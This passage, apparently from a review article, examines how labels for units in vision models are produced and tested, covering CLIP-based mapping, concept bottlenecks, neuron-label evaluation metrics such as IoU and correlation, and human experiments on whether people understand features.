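DeiT allows a direct check of the mapped labels, because its final layer has a vector for each ImageNet class. For each component, Balasubramanian and colleagues found the ten class names that best captured the variation in its output, first with DeiT's class vectors and then with CLIP's text vectors after mapping. On average, only 18.5% of the names matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the rotation penalty and 8% with a single map for all components. Two random sets of ten names out of 1,000 would share about 1%, so the map preserves some of the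 meaning. Most names differed even though the mapped vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with CLIP's, so a map can fit well overall and still give individual components quite different labels. For one component, DeiT's vectors gave names such as "wardrobe", "bathtub" and "dining table", while the mapped labels included "bathtub" and "dining table" but also "snorkel" and "red wolf".

Components often share a role, so Balasubramanian and colleagues also score every component for broad features such as "location" or "pattern", instead of relying on one label each. They tested these scores on pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In each of six models, they picked ten components associated with location but not with birds, and replaced their contributions with their dataset averages. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background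 rose in every model, for example from 73% to 82% in DeiT and from 80% to 91% in DINO.

This is evidence about what the vision model uses, because the intervention changes the model's own features. The words only helped choose where to intervene. Removing ten random components instead would show how much of the gain depends on that choice.

### A concept bottleneck without CLIP

Sammani and colleagues, whose word list is described in the section on vocabularies, object to explaining a classifier through CLIP because they think the explanation then depends on how CLIP measures similarity and may pick up its biases. Their method instead uses MiniLM, a text encoder trained on more than a billion pairs of texts.

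Sammani and colleagues keep the text encoder and the whole classifier fixed. They train only a small network between them, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which turns the classifier's image features into a vector f̃ in the text encoder's space. The text encoder turns each class name, in a phrase like "an image of a goldfish", into a vector u_i. If o_i is the probability that the original classifier gives to class i, the loss for an image is

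$$L=-\sum_i o_i\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad s_i=\tilde f\cdot u_i$$

The MLP therefore learns to reproduce the classifier's probabilities using similarities to class names. This requires images but no labels for them.

The bottleneck needs no further training. An image's score for a word is the similarity between f̃ and the word's vector, and the weight from a word to a class is the similarity between their two text vectors. With the word vectors as the rows of C and the class vectors as the rows of U, the class scores are

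$$(\tilde f\,C^{\top})(C\,U^{\top})$$

The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent for some of the 40 classifiers, before and after each step.

| Classifier | Original | After the MLP | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 73.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 79.3 |
| DINOv2-B | 84.2 | 84.4 | 82.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.5 | 87.3 | 86.4 |

The new method's best result was 86.4%, compared with 79.5% for Discover-then-Name with a CLIP ViT-B/16. Much of the difference probably comes from the stronger underlying classifier, since the new method reached 79.3% with a standard ViT-B/16.

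The main weakness is that the loss involves only class names. Suppose the vector for "goldfish" is (1, 0) and the vector for "fins" is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that the classifier is equally confident about two photographs of goldfish, but the fins are visible in only one. The MLP can send both photographs to (1, 0) without increasing the loss, and both then get a score of 0.8 for "fins". That score comes entirely from the relation between the two words. The method's errors suggest this happens in practice. For the duck called a drake, the top concepts included "Rihanna", because the text encoder associates "drake" with the musician Drake.

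The same problem affects explanations that look right. For a picture of a dumbbell, the top concept was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues relate this to a known bias in the training data, where many pictures of dumbbells include the arm lifting them. But a text encoder could also associate dumbbells with lifting from text alone.

In controls on the MLP, accuracy fell to about 0.1% (chance) when they randomised its weights or gave it the average image features, and to less than 2% when they gave it the features of another image. The class prediction therefore depends on the image and on what the MLP has learned, but these tests didn't examine the concept scores. In another test, on ten classes, setting five relevant concepts per class to zero lowered accuracy by about 20 points. This shows that the new bottleneck uses those concepts, but the original classifier has no such bottleneck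 and may not use them.

### Does the word come from the model?

A good map, like a successful linear probe, doesn't show that the classifier uses the information. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) show Text-to-Concept explaining the prediction "cat" with the word "cushions". For a picture with several objects, it explained "person" with "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel". Text-to-Concept compares words with the features of the whole image, so it returns the same words whichever class is being explained. Their method, TEXTER, generates an image that activates the neurons that contributed most to the prediction, then finds words for that image.

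In a later paper, *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) test whether the features that match a description affect the prediction. They calculate which small change to the classifier's features would make them more similar to the description after mapping into CLIP, then check whether this change raises or lowers the score of the predicted class. Their method, FaithTrace, chooses the description that raises the score most. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images for which each method's top description lowered the score. For each image, all methods chose from the same 130 descriptions, which language models had written for the predicted class.

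| Classifier | Random choice | Text-to-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0 | 43.8 | 30.9 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 39.0 | 25.4 | 3.6 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 35.4 | 29.9 | 2.3 |
| ViT | 62.1 | 42.1 | 27.4 | 0.7 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7 | 48.7 | 62.5 | 4.2 |

Text-to-Concept did much better than random choice, but its best description still pointed away from the predicted class in 35% to 49% of cases. FaithTrace's low figures are less informative because it selects descriptions by the same score that the table reports. The high figures for random choice are odd because the candidates were meant to suit the class. The modality gap may partly explain them, since moving towards any text vector also means moving towards the region where all text vectors lie, which could lower the class score regardless of the text's content.

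The direction for "fins" could raise the score for "goldfish" simply because CLIP places the two close together, so a positive influence also doesn't show where the word came from. FaithTrace relies on the same kind of map as Text-to-Concept, so an error in the map would affect both the explanation and its test.

One way to isolate the map's contribution is to fit it to an untrained network. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes this to measure how much a map between two networks learns by itself. The comparison matters because a linear probe can recover properties from random features, as Kutluozen and colleagues showed. If a map from an untrained network scored "red food" as well as a map from a trained one, the score would be weak evidence of what the model learned in training. Moayeri and colleagues mapped only trained models.

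Another control replaces the words with nonsense or breaks their link to the images. De Santis and colleagues gave VLG-CBM phrases such as "bird pizza", and in some examples it still predicted the right species from one or two of them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the concept labels among the training images. A model that relies on the labels' meaning should then perform no better than chance, but the paper reports strong leakage in Label-free CBM.

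Measuring the CLIP-free bottleneck's accuracy with nonsense words would probably not be very informative. If 20,000 word vectors of length one pointed in random directions in MiniLM's 384 dimensions, the product CᵀC in the formula for the class scores would be close to 52 times the identity matrix. That would multiply all the class scores by about the same number and leave the predictions almost unchanged.

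One could test the text encoder's contribution by swapping it for another and checking which concepts still rank highest. Sammani and colleagues tried four text encoders with a ResNet-50, but compared only class accuracy, which stayed between 75.7% and 75.8%. A more direct test would use pairs of images that get the same class probabilities but differ in one attribute, such as goldfish with visible and hidden fins. If the score for "fins" is the same for both, the word probably comes from the class name. If the score is higher when the fins are visible, the features contain information about them, and removing that information would show whether the classifier uses it.

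## Testing whether a label fits its unit

A label such as "dog" is a prediction that the unit responds strongly to pictures of dogs and weakly to other pictures. Researchers can test this prediction whichever method produced the label. The tests vary widely, and some common ones give the highest scores to labels that are clearly too general or too specific.

### Two vectors and a metric

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng fit evaluations from 19 earlier studies into one framework, NeuronEval. Each evaluation uses a metric to compare two vectors. The first holds the unit's activation on each probing image, and the second records whether each image contains the concept in the label. The values in the second vector can come from a dataset's annotations, crowdworkers, a model like CLIP or an image generator.

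The probing images should differ from those that produced the label, because a label can fit the original images by chance. The number of probing images also matters. In examples from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50 neurons became more accurate as the number rose from 100 to 50,000. For most metrics, the error in the score was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving the error takes four times as many images.

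Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the choice of metric with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit responds only to the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". If A is the set of images that activate the unit and C is the set of images that contain the concept, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

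| Label | Images with the concept | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every activating image shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because every picture of a dog or a cat activates the unit. Only IoU, the overlap measure from Network Dissection, ranks "pet" above all the other labels.

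Recall here is the share of activating images that contain the concept. This definition treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so the activating images are the cases to find. Papers that treat the unit as a detector of the concept call this share precision, and use recall for the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit.

### Why the top images favour general labels

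In the most common human test, people see the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the label describes them. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect this way. The share of "yes" answers measures recall, since the calculation includes only activating images. A label that is too broad can therefore get perfect recall, as "bird" would for a unit that responds only to flying birds.

A label that is too specific can also pass if the unit's responses vary in strength. If the pet unit responded a little more to dogs than to cats, its top images might all show dogs, and "dog" would get perfect recall on them. The test remains popular because people have to judge only a few images per unit.

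### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

A good metric should give the right label a higher score than one that is too specific or too general. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng check this with two tests that alter the vector marking which images contain a unit's correct concept, and each change should lower the score. The missing-labels test deletes each positive mark with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds positive marks to random images until there are about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too general.

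They applied the tests to eight sets of units from vision and language models, and to simulated units that match a concept exactly. For each metric, they counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passes if this happens for more than 90% of units on both tests, for both real and simulated units. The table gives the percentages for real units.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
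|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.41 | 99.92 | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45 | 99.26 | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.61 | 99.46 | passes |
| F1 | 93.68 | 99.82 | passes |
| IoU | 93.62 | 99.81 | passes |
| Recall | 98.66 | 0.00 | fails |
| Precision | 45.73 | 99.81 | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.79 | 70.37 | fails |

Correlation is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after subtracting each one's average. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all possible cut-offs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Only these five of the 18 metrics passed. Two others were borderline, including the WPMI function from CLIP-Dissect.

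Recall never falls in the extra-labels test because adding marks can't remove the concept from an activating image. Precision falls in only about half of the missing-labels tests because deleting marks at random doesn't change precision on average.

Most of the other failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit responds to 10 images out of 10,000, and a label fits those 10 and 10 others. Accuracy, the share of images on which the label and the unit agree, is still 99.9%, because almost all the images neither activate the unit nor contain the concept. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, and correlation from 1 to 0.71. This rarity is realistic, since each ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the images.

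The test adds images at random, unlike real labels that are too general. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng therefore also replaced ImageNet classes with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Recall still never fell, while correlation fell for 99.58% of the units. However, passing the tests doesn't make a metric reliable. When they added 1 to every activation in a concept bottleneck model, cosine similarity became almost useless for finding the right labels, although the units still responded to the same things. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the average.

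### Units whose concept is known

A further comparison used units with known meanings, mostly in the final layers of classifiers. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used each metric to score every combination of unit and label, then measured how well it ranked the correct combinations above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0. The average results over ten set-ups were 0.88 for correlation, 0.87 for cosine similarity, 0.84 for AUPRC, 0.81 for both F1 and IoU, and 0.67 for recall.

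Recall's performance depends on the available labels, which the average does not show. With only the 1,000 ImageNet classes as units and labels, recall scored 0.9989 for a vision transformer, nearly the same as correlation at 0.9998. Adding broader categories lowered recall's score to 0.0832 but correlation's only to 0.9399. Recall therefore works well when no label on the list is too general, which is seldom true of a vocabulary of common English words. As with CLIP-Dissect's test on class neurons, these results may not carry over to hidden units.

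### Asking people about more than the top images

Measuring correlation with human judgements requires information about images that don't activate the unit. Paying three people to judge all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 for one label. In the comparison of five labelling methods described earlier, Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost to $0.72 by showing 90 images per label, each to two people.

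They showed more of the images that strongly activate the unit and that SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, judged likely to contain the concept. They then gave these images less weight in the calculation to correct for overrepresenting them. Without a correction, such a selection brings back the bias of the top images. In the tests above, for example, correlation failed when half the images came from the unit's strongest activations and half were random.

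Mistakes by raters are a bigger problem for rare concepts. The crowdworkers' error rate was about 13%. If a concept is present in 50 of 50,000 images and one person judges each image, raters would wrongly mark about 6,500 images as containing the concept and correctly mark only 43 or 44. The researchers therefore calculate the probability that an image contains the concept from the raters' answers and an initial estimate. With an initial estimate of 1%, two "yes" answers raise the probability to only 31%.

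They also ran the calculation with SigLIP's predictions as the initial estimates. This could favour Linear Explanations, the winning method, because it uses SigLIP to produce its labels. But Linear Explanations also came first with the uniform 1% estimate, where its correlation on ResNet-50 was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for the runner-up. SigLIP still influenced which images people saw, so even this comparison is not completely independent of it.

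Even the best correlations are low, and poor labels may not be the only reason. In an automatic version of the test, Linear Explanations with dataset classes as labels scored 0.18 on ResNet-50 when limited to one concept per neuron, and 0.29 when it could combine several, about four on average. Some neurons therefore probably respond to more than any one of these labels covers.

### Testing labels on newly collected images

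Dalal and colleagues tested labels on pictures from a web search. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of scene, then used three methods to label the neurons in its last hidden layer, about 50 of which were active. The first was concept induction, their own search through the Wikipedia hierarchy, and the second was CLIP-Dissect. In the third, GPT-4 labelled each neuron from lists of objects in images that did and didn't activate it.

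They then searched Google Images for each label and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures activated the neuron. For the label "cross walk", 165 of 186 pictures (88.7%) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of the pictures found with other labels.

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |
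| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 |

GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for the most neurons, but several of its labels, such as "bedroom" and "kitchen", were names of the classifier's own classes. Concept induction produced more varied and specific labels.

The 80% rule measures precision in NeuronEval's sense. It can reject "animal" for the pet unit, but it would accept "dog". It also doesn't measure how often the neuron responds to other pictures. The label "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road, passed because 95.5% of the pictures showing one activated the neuron, but 85.0% of the other pictures did too, so almost any label would pass for that neuron.

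The definition of "activated" makes the rule even more lenient. The table captions give a threshold of 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, but Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, report the same percentages for any activation above zero. The original study also compared activations on a held-out fifth of the pictures. Activations were significantly higher for the labelled concept in 19 of 20 cases for concept induction, 8 of 8 for CLIP-Dissect and 25 of 27 for GPT-4. This is better evidence of a link between label and neuron, but a neuron that passes this test can still respond to many other things.

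Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler used higher thresholds to measure how often neurons responded to pictures that didn't match their labels. The "central reservation" neuron rose above 40% of its maximum for 19.7% of these pictures, and above 60% for 2.9%. Requiring several neurons to respond together also reduced responses to non-matching pictures. One "skyscraper" neuron responded to 99.4% of skyscraper pictures and 54.9% of others, while three neurons responded together to 95.4% of skyscraper pictures and 29.1% of others.

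They mistakenly treat the percentage of pictures without the labelled concept that still activate a neuron as the chance that a detection is wrong. For the "buffet" neuron, that percentage was 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of the maximum activation. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 pictures show a buffet. The neuron would respond to about 123 of the other 990, so at least 92% of its detections would be wrong, even if it found every buffet. The percentage also depends on which pictures are used, and was 25.8% at the same threshold on photographs from the scene dataset.

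### Generated images and labels that are too specific

A web search may return few suitable pictures for an unusual label. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use an image generator instead. They generate pictures from the label, record the unit's activations b on them, and compare these with its activations a on a control set of ordinary photographs. With m generated and n control images, the two scores are

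$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i<b_j],\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{\mathrm{sd}(a)}$$

AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control picture. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the unit's average activation on the generated pictures minus its average on the control pictures, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

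Kopf and colleagues tested the method on the class neurons of four classifiers. On a ResNet-18, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and randomly chosen ones 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped strongly. The method can therefore distinguish correct labels from unrelated ones, but distinguishing closely related labels such as "pet" and "dog" is harder.

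Suppose the pet unit's activation is 1 for pets and 0 for everything else, and a tenth of the control photographs show pets. All the pictures generated for "dog" or "pet" activate the unit, so both labels have an AUC of 0.90. If half the pictures generated for "animal" show pets, its AUC is 0.45. The score penalises "animal" for being too general, but it doesn't penalise "dog" for being too specific, because the pictures generated for "dog" include no cats.

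Oikarinen, Yan and Weng trace the bias to the vector that records the concept. This vector marks only the generated pictures as positive, although some control photographs may also contain the concept, so it resembles the vector in the missing-labels test. Metrics that react little to missing marks, such as this AUC and MAD, suit incomplete data. The same insensitivity makes them fail the missing-labels test, where their scores fell for only 53% and 60% of the real units, respectively.

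CLIP-Dissect looks much better in Kopf and colleagues' test on generated images than in Oikarinen and colleagues' crowd study. On the same ResNet-50 layer, its labels had an average AUC of 0.95 in the test, but in the crowd study their correlation with the activations was only 0.15 to 0.18, depending on the initial estimates. Part of the explanation is that pictures of what a label names can activate a neuron more than most other pictures do, even if the label covers only a small part of what activates it.

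A low score can reflect a poor generated image, a poor label or both. MILAN's labels had an average AUC of only 0.44 on that layer, but many of them were vague, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", and image generators have trouble with such prompts. Results also depended on how the prompt was worded. Prompts for close-ups worked well for objects, while a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes.

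Researchers still use generated images to evaluate labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy in their 2026 evaluation of LINE, and Bouanani and colleagues also measure how strongly a neuron responds to pictures generated from its label. These scores may favour labels that are too specific. To address this, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two into an F1 score. Another remedy is to have a model check each image, including the control photographs, for the concept.

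### When a unit responds and what it does

All these tests examine how the input determines the unit's activation, not how the activation affects the model's output. The imaginary pet unit has an IoU of 1 for "pet", but it would have no effect on any prediction if the next layer multiplied its activation by zero. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng consider both relationships equally important and suggest that a unit may need a different description for each.

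Answering the second question requires intervening on the unit. Changing the image instead gives less precise evidence. Some studies mask the part of an image that a description refers to and measure how the prediction changes. But Yamauchi and colleagues point out that "snake body" and "scaly texture" refer to nearly the same pixels. Masking those pixels removes both, so a change in the prediction doesn't show which one the classifier relied on. Masking works even less well for concepts that are relations between several things, because no single region contains them.

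## Experiments on whether people understand the features

Some experiments show people pictures that activate a unit, then ask them to predict how it will respond to a new picture. Unlike tests of a label, which check a word against a unit, these experiments don't use a word. If people can't predict the response, they haven't learned from the examples what the unit detects, and a label written from the same examples may be little more than a guess.

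### Choosing between two images

The usual task comes from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants see nine reference images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that hardly activate it. They also see two new images, one from each extreme, and choose the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

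The units were feature maps in GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network. Participants chose correctly in 92% of cases when the reference images were photographs, and in 82% when they were synthetic images, which an algorithm produces by adjusting pixels until the unit responds strongly. With no reference images, they were close to chance. Experts did no better than lay people. In a second experiment, participants were correct 73% of the time with a single strongly activating photograph, and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones.

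These figures are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and couldn't explain how they had done it. Participants can choose correctly without knowing what the unit means. For example, if the reference images for the imaginary unit that responds only to pets show dogs and cats, and the new images show a dog and a truck, participants who think the unit detects dogs, animals or fur will all choose the dog.

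Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to compare nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. With photographs, people answered about 80% of the trials correctly for all nine models, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. People did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, although the models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. One reason to expect an improvement was that larger models have more units, and so might rely less on superposition.

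Even the 80% figure applies only to the images that activate a unit most strongly. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These images still activate the unit more than almost all others do, yet performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably understandable in the harder ones. Seeing a unit's strongest examples therefore gave people only a limited idea of its behaviour, and label tests that use only the top images have the same weakness.

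### Correct answers by elimination

Participants can sometimes solve the task without working out what the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, describe a trial in which it was easier to see that the unit did not detect monkeys than to say what it did detect. If the weakly activating images all show monkeys and one of the two new images does too, participants can choose the other by elimination. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants had said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

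In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut helps. They repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, around position 25,000 out of 50,000. These images contain little or no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have been right half the time. They were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and in 53.6% of 1,840 trials for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Both results are significantly above 50%.

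In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting these baselines reverses the order, with ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own. The reversal depends on the method of correction. If each model's gain is instead divided by the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, the two are level at about 57% (23 of 40 possible points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 of 46.4 for ViT-B/32). ResNet-50's lead disappears under either correction, so small differences between models' uncorrected scores on this task aren't reliable.

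### Neurons compared with learned directions

The units in these experiments were neurons, which may respond to several unrelated things. Colin and colleagues' 2024 study tested whether people understand learned directions better. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder, which approximates a table of activations A by

$$A\approx ZD^{\top},\qquad Z\ge 0,\; D\ge 0$$

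Each column of D is a direction, and Z records how active each direction is for each input. Colin and colleagues preferred this method to an SAE because the activations they studied are never negative and the method's results are more stable.

For each of 80 neurons in a ResNet-50, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They used the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten as the neuron's counterpart. They did the same for VGG16, an older convolutional network. A gradient-based estimate showed that the directions affected the networks' outputs at least as much as the neurons did, so the neurons were not being compared with irrelevant directions.

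In the second and third experiments, the researchers tried to prevent participants from answering by elimination. They chose weakly activating images from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Network | Weakly activating images | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | any class | 78.8 | 83.5 |
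| ResNet-50 | matched classes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | matched classes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Participants did significantly better with the learned directions each time. Scores for directions also rose with depth in both networks, while scores for neurons showed no reliable trend. This would make sense if later layers combine more features in each neuron.

Neurons in ResNet-50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand, but ResNet-50's learned directions were easier to understand than VGG16's. Colin and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-50 relying more on superposition. They measured how concentrated each direction is on individual neurons, from 0 for a direction that uses all neurons equally to 1 for a direction that coincides with a single neuron. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16. Testing ResNet-50's neurons one by one would therefore underestimate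 how understandable its features are.

The advantage of learned directions is probably real but modest, at 4 to 9 points. Elimination added about as much in the later control experiment, and it may not help equally with neurons and directions. Colin and colleagues looked through the matched trials and concluded that the matching had only partly worked. The setup also favoured the directions, because all the pictures that illustrated a direction came from the 2,900 images the researchers had already selected for its neuron. Participants therefore did not see what else in the dataset might activate the direction.

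### Pointing at a feature and describing it

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two new tasks and compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models, trained on class labels. DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP are foundation models, meaning they were trained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are all about the same size.

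The units were latents of SAEs trained on each model's final features. To select them, Colin and colleagues trained a linear classifier for ImageNet on top of each model. They then took one image from each of 559 broad categories and, for each image, picked the three latents that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. They left out latents active on more than 10% of image patches. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different latents per model.

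In both tasks, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the latent, along with a heatmap of each photograph showing where the latent is active. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph. Colin and colleagues call success at this task "localizability". The second task measures what they call "semanticity". Participants described the latent in a short phrase and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

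Each click gets a score based on the new photograph's heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let p_μ be the corresponding share for the average value of the heatmap. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a latent is active in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels have below-average activation. A click on a pixel at the 40th percentile scores 0.25, at the 80th percentile 0.5, and at the 90th percentile 0.75. For a latent with more spread-out activation, where only 50% of the pixels are below average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.9. Without this adjustment, a click at the 90th percentile would score the same for both latents, although it is much closer to the average for the first.

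Clicking on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, although Colin and colleagues describe that score as chance. In the first example, clicking at random would give 0.35 on average, so luck helps less when a latent is active in a small area. This task has no wrong image to eliminate, but participants could still take a shortcut by clicking on the main object, which is more realistic than clicking at random. Someone who ignores the examples and clicks on the dog will do well whenever the latent responds to part of a dog. Repeating the task with uninformative examples, as in the earlier control experiment, would show how much this shortcut helps for each model.

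Semanticity is measured by two scores, plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, Colin and colleagues cropped each of the nine photographs around the peak of its heatmap and averaged CLIP's cosine similarity between the crops and the description. Because of the modality gap, the values lie between 0.13 and 0.35. For comparison, descriptions of other latents average 0.19. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent, as measured by a text encoder. A latent that everyone misinterprets in the same way would have high agreement and low plausibility.

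### Supervised models compared with foundation models

The table gives the median scores for each model, with localizability multiplied by 100.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
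| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did significantly better than each of the four foundation models. Models that scored higher on localizability also tended to score higher on plausibility (a correlation of 0.84), although one task involves pointing and the other writing. SigLIP, which learns from text, was near the bottom on every measure, so learning from text did not make features easier to understand. Colin and colleagues speculate that foundation models may develop features that are effective but unlike any that people would use.

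ViT-B's lead in localizability depends partly on the heatmap method. The main analysis used RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the latent's activation changes. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom. The clicking task is therefore good evidence that people understand the latents of DINOv2 and SigLIP less well than ViT-B's, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of DINOv3 and CLIP.

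Plausibility scoring has a different problem, because CLIP judges the descriptions and is also one of the models under study. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other image–text models. ViT-B always scored higher than the foundation models and SigLIP always came last, so the overall result doesn't depend on using CLIP as the judge. CLIP's own rank did change, from first of the four foundation models when CLIP did the scoring to third when BLIP did. But all the judges score descriptions using only crops from the most strongly activating images, so a description that is too general can still score well.

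The choice of latents may also favour the supervised models. Colin and colleagues chose latents that help with recognising ImageNet classes, and a model trained to recognise classes probably has features that resemble object categories. The models might rank differently on latents that matter for judging depth or counting objects, or on earlier layers, since the study covered only the final features. In the 2023 comparison, later layers were clearly easier to understand than earlier ones in the two CLIP models, while most other models showed no substantial trend. CLIP may therefore look better in Colin and colleagues' study than it would across all its layers.

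Low scores can also have several causes. Colin and colleagues treat each SAE latent as having one meaning, but participants might fail because a latent has several meanings, because its one meaning is unfamiliar, or because the nine photographs illustrate it badly. The scores are unreliable for individual latents, because the main study tested many latents only a few times each. A pilot experiment had found that testing more units improved the estimate for a model faster than testing each unit more often.

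### Confidence in wrong readings

People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had understood a latent. It correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility, but this ranking means little on its own because the models' average confidence varied only from 3.38 to 3.68.

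Recording confidence helps to separate latents that people find ambiguous, where they are unsure and their descriptions differ, from latents they misread, where they are sure of a description that doesn't fit. For example, if all nine photographs show dogs on lawns and the latent responds to the grass, a participant may overlook the heatmaps, write "dog" and choose the highest confidence rating. The description then gets a low plausibility score because the crops show mostly grass.

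The same thing can happen to a researcher who finds a latent's meaning obvious from its top images. DINOv2 is a good example because other researchers have treated its features as a reference for interpretable representations. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) argues that researchers must measure whether people can understand a model, and that independent evaluators should judge this rather than experts who confirm what they already expect.

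### Locality and similarity to human judgements

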